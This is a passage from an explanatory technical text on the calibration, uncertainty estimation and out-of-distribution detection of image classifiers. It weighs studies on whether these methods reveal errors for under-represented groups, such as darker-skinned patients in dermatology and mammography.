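Temperature scaling would not fix this problem, because the loss on all 1,000 pictures is lowest at a temperature of 1, which leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. With two labels, group A would need a temperature of 0.9 and group B would need 2.3. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that developers rarely check calibration over the whole population, let alone within groups.

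IBM's service seems to have been overconfident on darker-skinned women in the 2017 test by Buolamwini and Gebru. It classified 65.3% of them correctly, but its confidence scores for them were all about 0.75 or higher, so average confidence exceeded accuracy by at least about 10 points. For lighter-skinned men, confidence and accuracy were both close to 100%. This comparison treats IBM's score as a probability, which the company may not have intended.

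Comparing calibration between groups can mislead when the groups differ in size. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained classifiers on photographs from Brazil to tell malignant from benign skin conditions. Several measures, including ECE, initially suggested that calibration was worse for dark-skinned patients. But the dataset had about 20 times as many pictures of light-skinned patients, and the difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

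Expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes predictions at 80% confidence, a bin of 500 pictures will show an average gap of about 1.4 percentage points between accuracy and confidence by chance alone. In a bin of five pictures, accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%, and the average gap is about 13 points. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these chance differences add up across bins instead of cancelling.

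The Brazilian study found no evidence of worse calibration on dark skin, but it could easily have missed a real difference. Only 1,494 pictures were labeled with a skin type, which implies about 70 of dark-skinned patients, and each test used only a fraction of those.

*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) looked for miscalibration by sex, age and skin type in the three best entries in a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It found that the models often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data. It could not compare calibration across all skin types, because only one of its two datasets recorded skin type, and that dataset's 603 pictures included too few of the three darkest types to analyse.

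Evidence on the effect of geography is also limited. Roschewitz and colleagues included eye scans from different places, but the equipment and the share of patients with the disease differed too, so their results cannot isolate the effect of geography.

Developers who know each person's group can fit a separate temperature for each group, but they need enough labelled pictures to do so. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) compared this approach with one that adjusts confidence according to how unusual a picture is, without using skin type. The researchers had 1,950 pictures of the two lightest skin types for fitting the correction, but only 555 of the two darkest. They had expected that the second method might do better than separate temperatures, because some groups had too few pictures for a reliable fit. The second method improved accuracy and calibration for every group.

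## Can a classifier estimate how little it knows?

A classifier may give "cat" a probability of 50% because the picture is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, or because it is a clear picture of a kind that was rare in training. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training pictures would not remove it. The second, called epistemic, comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more pictures of the right kind could reduce it. A separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty might therefore warn developers about people missing from their training data.

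A single softmax output cannot show whether a classifier is uncertain because the picture is ambiguous or because it has too little relevant training data. Most methods therefore compare the predictions of several networks, or several versions of one network, that all fit the training pictures well. The predictions should be similar when the training pictures provide enough information to label a new picture, and should differ when they don't.

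### Splitting uncertainty in two

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which depends on how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. With two labels it is highest at 50/50, where it equals 1 bit. Now suppose that M networks give the same picture the predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾, and that p̄ is their average. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, set out the standard decomposition:

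H(p̄) = mean of H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + [H(p̄) − mean of H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)]

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which measures how uncertain the individual networks' predictions are. The bracket is the epistemic part, the extra uncertainty due only to differences between the networks' predictions. It is called mutual information, and it equals the information about the label that we would gain, on average, by learning which network to trust.

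The table applies the formula to three networks and two labels, "cat" and "dog".

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.00 bits |

In the first two rows, the average prediction is 50/50, so the total is 1 bit. In the second row, two of the networks are fairly sure, with entropies of 0.47 bits each, so the mean over all three networks is (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.65 bits. The remaining 0.35 bits come from disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating the two parts separately, notes that a user should be uncertain in both kinds of case. But a sharper photo might help in the first row, while more training pictures might help in the second.

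If the picture in the third row shows a dog, all three networks are wrong, yet both parts of the uncertainty are small. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so it gives the same result whether the answer the networks share is right or wrong. Networks trained on the same pictures can easily share errors. For example, several networks trained on Waterbirds would probably all learn to use the background and agree on the wrong label for a waterbird on land.

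### Where the predictions come from

During training, many networks use dropout, which sets a random fraction of their units to zero at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training. The same picture goes through the network many times, with different units missing each time, and the variation in the results is used to estimate the network's uncertainty. The method requires no extra training, but every picture needs many passes. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, used 100 passes for each breast X-ray.

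Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, this is because the thinned copies are too similar to represent the full range of networks that would fit the data, as the method assumes they do. The estimate also depends on the fraction of units the developer chooses to drop.

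A deep ensemble consists of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks usually settle on quite different solutions, and Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the main reason the method works. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which need five times the computing power and storage of one. The method assumes that varying the starting weights reveals whatever the data don't determine.

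The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and estimates how far each weight could move before the loss rose noticeably. The more slowly the loss rises, the wider the range of values that would fit the data almost as well as the trained one. The method describes these plausible values with a bell curve centred on the trained weights and calculates how much the predictions vary across them.

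Estimating uncertainty for millions of weights takes a lot of computation, so developers often do it only for the final layer, which they can do without retraining the network. Even this reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks on inputs far from the training data. But the method treats the features that reach the final layer as correct, so if the network never learned useful features for some group of people, the estimate doesn't account for that.

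Distance-aware networks estimate uncertainty from how far a picture lies from the training examples, rather than from disagreement among predictions. One of them, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), limits how much each layer can stretch or squash its inputs, so that pictures far apart in pixels stay far apart in features. Its final layer then becomes less certain as distance from the training examples grows. SNGP needs special training, but classifying a picture takes little more computation than a single pass through the network. The method relies on distance in the network's features corresponding to unfamiliarity. It could expose some errors on which an ensemble's members would agree, but only if the features capture what is unusual about the picture.

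### Which method works best?

Deep ensembles have the strongest record under distribution shift. Gillis and Trappenberg cite several independent benchmarks, including Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted images, in which ensembles beat dropout and other approximate methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. SNGP roughly matched ensembles on calibration and detection with much less computation. According to the survey, the ensembles' lead shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

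Methods that approximate an ensemble with fewer computing resources tend to lose the variety that makes ensembles useful. One of them, BatchEnsemble, stores a single set of weights and adjusts it slightly for each member. A 2026 test cited in the survey found that its members behaved almost identically and detected unfamiliar inputs poorly.

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, compared an ensemble of ten networks with two estimates that need only one network and are closely related to the Laplace approximation. One assumes that the training labels are equally noisy everywhere. The other allows the noise to vary and estimates how the prediction would change if training examples were removed one at a time. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting wrong answers on CIFAR-10. This is the chance that a random wrong answer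 gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Older network (ResNet) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Equal-noise estimate, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out estimate, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Equal-noise estimate, final layer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out estimate, final layer | 0.82 | 0.71 |

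All the methods gave wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones more often than not. The best single-network estimates were nearly as good as the ensemble's and took minutes instead of hours, but restricting them to the final layer lost information. The test and training pictures came from the same distribution, so these results probably reflect favourable conditions. The comparison also omits ordinary softmax confidence, so it doesn't show how much the extra computation helped.

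A test on bird photographs gave a similar result. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used an ensemble that first detects features such as leg colour and then names the species. Epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.46 to −0.48 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty, with many exceptions. In one photo of a groove-billed ani, the five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 2%, 59%, 97%, 3% and 99%. The ensemble named the wrong species, but a user would have had warning from the detectors' disagreement.

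### What disagreement leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". Their argument starts from a standard result in statistics. If we could train a model many times on fresh data, its average squared error at one input would be

(average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions around their average

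The first term is the squared bias, the part of the error that repeats every time a model is trained. Disagreement between models can reveal only the second term, the variance, because computing the bias requires the correct label. In the example of the three networks that gave a dog a 98% probability of being a cat, the variance is zero and the squared bias is 0.98², or about 0.96.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with one input and one numerical output. In part of the input range, the true curve changed rapidly and the data contained almost no noise. A deep ensemble smoothed over these changes and treated the resulting errors as noise, so its aleatoric estimate was too high. Its epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks had all smoothed the curve in much the same way.

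They also object that a deep ensemble captures only part of the variance. Its members all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement does not reflect how predictions would change with different training examples. To measure this, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more than the ensemble's estimate. Training networks on resampled versions of one dataset still gave too low an estimate.

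This omission could be especially large for small groups. Waterbirds contains only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, and every member of an ensemble trains on the same 56. A different 56 might change the predictions for that group considerably, while predictions for landbirds on land, which have thousands of training pictures, would hardly change.

Jiménez and colleagues found the same faults on a real dataset, but that task also involved predicting a number. They reason that methods that fail on a simple curve are unlikely to do better on complicated data. Their reasoning is plausible, but it does not show how large the error would be for an image classifier.

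An error shared by all sampled versions of a model can go undetected in images as well. In *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, Huang and Mayer (2026) studied a detector that sorts aircraft in overhead images into nine types and an "other" category. They used the Laplace approximation to draw 16 versions of its final layer. The detector never ranked the ARJ21, the type with the fewest training examples, as the most likely class. Yet the mutual information between ARJ21 and "other" was only 0.084, compared with 0.387 for two types that the detector had learned but still confused. It was low because all 16 versions ranked another class above the ARJ21.

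Huang and Mayer found a better indicator in the final layer, which adds a constant to each label's score whatever the picture shows. The indicator is how uncertain that constant remains after training, and it was highest for the ARJ21. But across the ten labels, its correlation with one divided by the number of training examples was 0.997, so a developer could have learned almost the same thing by counting the examples. That count is possible because every training picture has a label, whereas an under-represented group of people usually has no label of its own to count.

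### Problems with the formula itself

Other critics accept disagreement as a signal but question how the formula measures it. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) found several inconsistencies in the formula and doubted that the two parts should simply add up to the total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists one of these inconsistencies, that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance.

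An example with two labels shows this. Suppose we know nothing, and represent that with networks whose probabilities for "cat" are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The epistemic part is then about 0.28 bits, which is less than the 0.35 bits for the three networks at 90%, 50% and 10%. It would be 1 bit if half the networks gave "cat" 100% and the other half gave it 0%.

The formula also separates the two kinds of uncertainty imperfectly. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an ensemble on photos of faces whose expressions several people had labelled. Disagreement between those people is a reasonable sign that a face is ambiguous, so it should match the aleatoric part. Its rank correlation with the aleatoric part was 0.657, but its correlation with the epistemic part was nearly as high, at 0.586.

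Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof that good estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty must be correlated, so some overlap is expected. They also report that the estimates are harder to separate when networks start from pretrained weights, as many image classifiers do. A developer who used the epistemic part to decide which pictures to collect would spend some of the effort on faces that are inherently hard to read.

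Variance can also understate uncertainty about rare labels. Toure and Stephens point out that if a label's average probability is μ, the variance of that probability cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). At an average of 1%, the limit is about 0.01, however much the networks' underlying scores differ. Dividing the variance by 2μ corrects for this and gives each label's share of the epistemic uncertainty.

They tested the correction on a classifier that graded diabetic eye damage from photographs of the retina. When the most uncertain cases went to a doctor, using the corrected scores for the serious grades instead of mutual information lowered their summary measure of missed serious cases by 34.7%. The correction can target serious disease directly because it is a label, but it has no such way to target patients who are rare in the data and have an ordinary diagnosis.

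### Removing a group from the training data

The most direct way to test whether epistemic uncertainty reveals a missing group is to remove one from the training data. Nodet and George did this with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They merged the ten original classes into two broad ones, such as tops and bottoms, and trained a network to tell these apart. Before training, they removed all the pictures of one original class and gave another class random labels. In one run, they removed bags and randomized the labels for trousers. The missing items still had a correct broad label, so they were unfamiliar members of a known class, like people from a group that the training photos left out.

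The equal-noise estimate gave the missing items a higher uncertainty than other test pictures, with an AUROC of 0.80 for digits and 0.69 for clothing. For clothing, a random picture from the missing group had a lower uncertainty than a random picture from the other groups in about three comparisons out of ten. The leave-one-out estimate did about as well. The results varied widely between the five runs, by ±0.10 for digits and ±0.19 for clothing, so in some runs the clothing estimates may have been little better than guessing.

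Bad labels were much easier to find. The ratio of the two estimates identified the randomly labelled class with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothing. Uncertainty also gave some indication of where new data would help. The estimates predicted which errors would be corrected when the researchers added the missing pictures and continued training, with an AUROC of about 0.8 for digits and between 0.63 and 0.68 for clothing.

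So uncertainty rises for a missing group, but not reliably. Deep ensembles, which the experiment did not include, might have done better. But the increase could be smaller for a missing group of people. The experiment removed whole types of object, and a photo of someone with dark skin probably looks more like the photos of people in a training set than a bag looks like a skirt.

### The case for using the estimates anyway

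Defenders of mutual information mostly point to its usefulness. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites its success in choosing which examples to label next, catching errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs, while acknowledging its drawbacks. Li and colleagues dispute that uncertainty is the right signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The defence holds for catching errors when the estimate is too low for all images, because it can still rank them usefully. It fails when the estimate is too low mainly for one group, because that group's errors are then ranked among the safest answers.

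Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, responds to Jiménez and colleagues. Hoarau accepts that nobody can estimate epistemic uncertainty completely, but argues that users can trust an estimate locally if it passes a test called epistemic calibration. The test groups inputs for which the models' predictions have the same distribution. Within each group, the variance of the predictions must equal their average squared distance from the true frequency of the label. On CIFAR-10, simplified to ten yes-or-no tasks, Monte Carlo dropout came fairly close to this standard.

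Like ordinary calibration, the test pools pictures with similar predictions, regardless of who is in them, so the average can hide one group's errors. An ensemble whose networks all give their chosen label 98% probability passes if 98% of the answers are right, even if every error is on a picture from the same small group. Hoarau's experiments also did not include a distribution shift.

Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to treat the estimates as lower bounds, to combine several methods, and to check for bias separately with held-out data. For an under-represented group, that check requires labelled pictures of the group, which the developers may not have.

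### Is uncertainty higher for under-represented people?

The clearest evidence that a classifier can estimate how little it knows comes from census records, not images. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) trained models to predict income and estimated their uncertainty with dropout and with a Bayesian network. With both methods, the smaller a group's share of the training data, the more of its members had highly uncertain predictions. However, the groups were defined by both sex and income, and the smallest was women with high incomes. The models' uncertainty about them may partly reflect how hard it is to predict a rare outcome. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) also found significant differences in uncertainty between demographic groups on many datasets.

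Medical images show no such regular pattern. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to rate breast density on mammograms from 33 clinics. The table shows the classifier's agreement with radiologists (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) alongside two measures of uncertainty. The first is one minus the softmax confidence, averaged over the dropout passes, and the second is the variance between the passes.

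| Patients | Share of data | Agreement | 1 − confidence | Dropout variance (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 0.292 | 3.9 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 4.3 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 0.296 | 3.5 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.625 | 0.286 | 3.7 |

The classifier did worst on Hispanic patients. Their softmax uncertainty was the lowest of any group, but their dropout variance was the highest, so in this case the extra computation for dropout revealed a problem that softmax confidence did not. Asian patients made up less than 2% of the data, yet their dropout variance was the same as that of white patients. Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty overall. The test set probably included only about 140 Asian patients, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

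The results were equally mixed across X-ray machines. A group of rare machine types, which supplied 2.5% of the data, had the lowest agreement (0.551) and the highest dropout variance (5.9). But the machine type with the second-lowest agreement (0.599) had the lowest variance (3.2), so a hospital using it would have received worse results than most, with the lowest estimate of uncertainty.

Kundu and colleagues also measured dropout uncertainty in their study of mammograms from Emory University, and found that it stayed within a narrow range across all subgroups, while performance varied more widely. The model found only 51.3% of suspicious or malignant cases among white patients aged 80 or over, compared with 67.9% overall. Only about 3% of the mammograms were suspicious or malignant, so the missed cases could have had high uncertainty without raising a group's average by much.

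For a doctor, it is more useful to know whether uncertainty is higher on the images the model gets wrong. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, examined this for 24,947 images of skin lesions, comparing patients under 60 with older ones. They set aside the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. With ordinary training, accuracy rose in both age groups and the gap between them narrowed, so the model's extra errors in the group where it was less accurate usually came with higher uncertainty. They measured total uncertainty, however, so the result does not isolate the epistemic part.

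They then trained on equal numbers of images from the two age groups. This narrowed the initial gap but lowered accuracy in both groups, and setting aside uncertain predictions now widened the gap instead of narrowing it. Balancing also reduced the training set from 19,152 to 14,502 images, which may partly explain the worse results. Group DRO, which kept all the images, gave slightly better accuracy, but setting aside uncertain cases still widened the gap a little for some rare diagnoses.

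None of these studies compared uncertainty across skin tones in everyday photographs, so they cannot show whether uncertainty would have been high for the pictures in Alciné's library. Ensembles may still help such users by making fewer errors. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which averaging several models sometimes improved results for disadvantaged groups.

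## Can a detector recognise images from outside the training distribution?

Uncertainty estimates concern which label is right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns whether a picture comes from the training distribution at all. A detector computes a score S(x) for how unusual a picture x is, and flags the picture if the score reaches a threshold λ:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that supports 40 methods, uses this form. Many of the methods work with an already trained classifier and differ only in how they calculate the score.

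### Scores from the classifier's output

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 flags pictures with low softmax confidence:

S(x) = 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

It needs no extra data or training. The energy score, which dates from 2020, also uses the overall level of the label scores, which softmax discards:

S(x) = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives an airplane scores of 4 and 0, and a real cat scores of 9 and 5. The gap is 4 in both cases, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 98% for both images. The energy score is −4.02 for the airplane and −9.02 for the cat, so the airplane counts as more unusual. This works only because the airplane's scores were lower overall, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

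### Scores from distance

Other detectors use the features that reach the classifier's final layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's features, z, lie from the nearest class average, μ_c:

S(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

The matrix Σ measures how much the features vary within classes, so a deviation adds less to the score in a direction where training pictures vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score for the first feature and 0.09 for the second.

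The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training picture:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but searching through the training images takes time. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) propose a faster alternative in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their score measures how much the diversity of a class's features would increase if the new image were added, and gives most weight to the classes to which the classifier assigns high probability.

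### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. During training, the network also receives pictures that belong to none of its classes, and its loss falls when it gives all labels equal probability on them:

loss = average loss on labelled pictures + α × average loss on outliers

The constant α sets how much the outliers matter. The hope is that low confidence on these outliers will carry over to other unfamiliar pictures.

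*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) shows that training on outliers can help when they resemble the images the detector will be used on. The outliers were 1,111 cases from 68 rare skin conditions. Without them, softmax confidence detected unseen conditions with an AUROC of 0.721. Training on them, with a loss designed for the purpose, raised the AUROC to 0.794.

### Why a generative model can prefer foreign images

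A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, so it can estimate a likelihood, p(x), for any new image. A detector can flag images with a low likelihood, but Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave images from outside the training distribution a higher likelihood than images from inside it.

Likelihood can fail to identify unfamiliar images partly because the most likely single image can be quite unlike a typical one. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number came independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every image would lie about √3072, or 55, units from the origin. Yet the density is highest at the origin, where every number is zero and the image is a block of one colour. A detector that used likelihood would rank this block as more ordinary than almost any image the model had learned from.

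Researchers have tried to measure typicality instead, but they have to choose which property should be typical. For example, the block's distance from the origin is very unusual, but the average of its numbers is typical.

Another reason is that models can assign likelihood based on simple patterns among neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of picture share. Li and colleagues tested an image generator trained on ImageNet and found that it often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on. Its loss therefore failed to distinguish the textures from the training data, although it worked fairly well for detecting photos of plants and animals.

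Likelihood also depends on how common each kind of picture is. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds will assign a much lower likelihood to a typical dog than to a typical cat. In the same way, a perfect model of the training distribution would assign lower likelihoods to pictures of a rare group of people simply because the group is rare.

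### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP can act as a detector without further training. The developer writes a caption for each known label, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model scores how well the picture fits each one. A simple detector applies softmax to these scores and flags the picture if the highest result is below a threshold.

Another kind of detector adds captions for many things outside the label list. If "cat" and "dog" together receive 15% of the probability and the outside captions receive 85%, the detector flags the picture. This partly solves the airplane problem, because the detector no longer has to match the airplane to either "cat" or "dog". But the result depends on the captions the developer chooses and the associations the model has learned.

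### What a flag is worth

FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) photos that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Suppose a service receives one million photos, 1% of them OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 60%. At that threshold, the detector would accept 6,000 of the 10,000 OOD photos and reject 49,500 of the 990,000 ordinary ones.

| | Photos | Flagged | Accepted |
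|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| OOD | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 53,500 | 946,500 |

Only 4,000 of the 53,500 flagged photos (7.5%) are OOD, so there are about 12 false alarms for every correct flag. The detector also misses 6,000 OOD photos.

If the detector caught every OOD photo at the same threshold, the share of correct flags would rise only to 17%, because ordinary photos far outnumber OOD ones. If it caught 4,000 OOD photos, it could flag only 0.4% of ordinary photos, instead of 5%, for half its flags to be correct.

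OpenOOD v1.5 defines FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ordinary pictures flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD ones, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. Under the OpenOOD definition, an FPR95 of 60% would mean 594,000 false alarms in this example. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 divides out-of-distribution (OOD) images into near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from in-distribution images, and far-OOD images, which are easier. For classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, a smaller, hand-selected set. The table gives AUROCs from Pasarkar and Dieng, averaged over three classifier designs.

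| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Improved Mahalanobis | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Vendi novelty | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Detectors can work well when out-of-distribution (OOD) images are very different from the training images. On SSB-hard, though, even the best detector ranks a random in-distribution image as more unusual than a random OOD image in a quarter of comparisons. The nearest-neighbour score is the best of the four detectors on textures but barely better than guessing on SSB-hard, so a detector's success on one kind of OOD image does not reliably predict its success on another.

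Ten years of research have brought moderate gains. Softmax confidence has an average AUROC of 0.82 and the newest method has 0.89, but four of the ten other methods in the comparison scored below softmax confidence. Pasarkar and Dieng both ran the comparison and designed the winning method, so an independent comparison might find a smaller lead.

Detector rankings also depend on the classifier. Two methods that rescale the network's internal activity did better than Vendi novelty on an older design, ResNet-50, but not consistently on newer ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers and found that many were tuned to the standard way of training a network and did worse when the training changed. Detectors that used richer internal features were more robust. A developer therefore has to test a detector on the classifier it will be used with.

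### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem. Output-based scores measure only uncertainty about the label, and distance-based scores measure only how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. A classifier is not trained to learn features that would show whether a picture comes from a different distribution.

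In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. The network had not needed features that separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

This network had only three classes, and one with hundreds of animal classes would have to learn finer distinctions, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet. For each network, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD pictures, which gave it information that no real detector would have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on difficult sets, so the features seem to lack some of the necessary information.

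Features can contain information that distinguishes OOD images but is hard to use. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular OOD set, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD images to expect cannot choose the right directions in advance.

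Output-based scores also struggle with the many ImageNet photos that show several objects, because a classifier can reasonably be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared such photos with OOD pictures, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were so confident on pictures of striped textures that the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for energy, entropy and the highest raw score.

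They went on to test the usual remedies:

- Adding distance-based and output-based scores together helped on textures, but not consistently elsewhere.
- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes. However, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known classes whose appearance had changed.
- A separate "other" class worked only for familiar kinds of outlier. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines, and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers could recognise bottles and cans as "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice.
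- Epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the training set grew. With unlimited pictures of the known classes, a model would have nothing left to learn about them, but foreign pictures would still exist. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more data shrank the uncertainty and brought detection down towards the level of an ordinary network.
- Larger models with more training data did better, but slowly. The features of the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still left more than 5% error on the hardest set even for the classifier trained on both kinds of picture.

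The loss of accuracy from outlier exposure is the most worrying result for under-represented people, because their photos are unfamiliar examples of known classes. Li and colleagues measured the loss on distorted images and other image collections of everyday objects, so we don't know how large it is for photos of people.

They call the last error irreducible, which may be too strong, because their test classifier could draw only flat boundaries between the two kinds of picture and a more flexible one might separate them better. The best real detector still did considerably worse than the test classifier, which supports the point that detectors fail to use much of the information in the features.

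Defenders of OOD detection can point to the AUROC of 0.97 on iNaturalist, where the scores are useful even if they measure something other than whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well and that training on many classes helps. Their objection is strongest when a service's operators cannot predict what kinds of images it will receive.

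### When is detection possible at all?

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a learner that sees only ordinary examples and must later separate them from OOD ones. They proved that detection can be impossible to learn even if no image can be both ordinary and OOD. Any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between ordinary and OOD images, so a detector has to assume something about where the boundary lies.

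Detection is learnable if every OOD image is at least some known distance τ from every possible ordinary image. The learner can then accept images that are closer than τ to a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an OOD image, and it accepts more of the ordinary ones as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of image do not overlap and the density of either kind changes smoothly. In general, nobody can say in advance how many examples the learner will need, but there is an upper limit on that number if the ordinary images occupy a region of bounded size.

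Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. Their result partly answers those who are pessimistic about detection, but it does not show that the photos in a particular service have these properties.

Even a sound detector can fail on a rare kind of picture. The distance rule, for example, rejects an ordinary picture unless a similar one has appeared in training. If a kind of picture makes up one in 100,000 examples, a random training set of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The guarantee applies to the average error, which stays tiny even if the detector rejects every picture of that kind.

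### Faulty benchmarks

Some apparent detector failures are caused by flaws in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The documents labelled "OOD" were memos, but both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference set of ordinary documents included memos. The detector correctly rated them as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

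The episode suggested a test for such leaks. If a classifier trained with the correct answers separates the two sets almost perfectly while every detector does badly, the supposedly new class may have been in the training data. In experiments, this test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

Balachandran applied it to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It gave a warning for only one, in which CIFAR-10 pictures serve as the OOD images for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair. The leak therefore does not explain the weak results on standard image benchmarks. Those benchmarks have had a different fault. Balachandran cites a 2023 study which found that more than half the pictures in some popular OOD sets showed objects from the training classes. The same study introduced NINCO, a cleaner replacement.

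Correcting the leak did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 clean tests, a classifier with access to the answers separated ordinary from OOD examples with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without that access matched it.

### A person is not a new class

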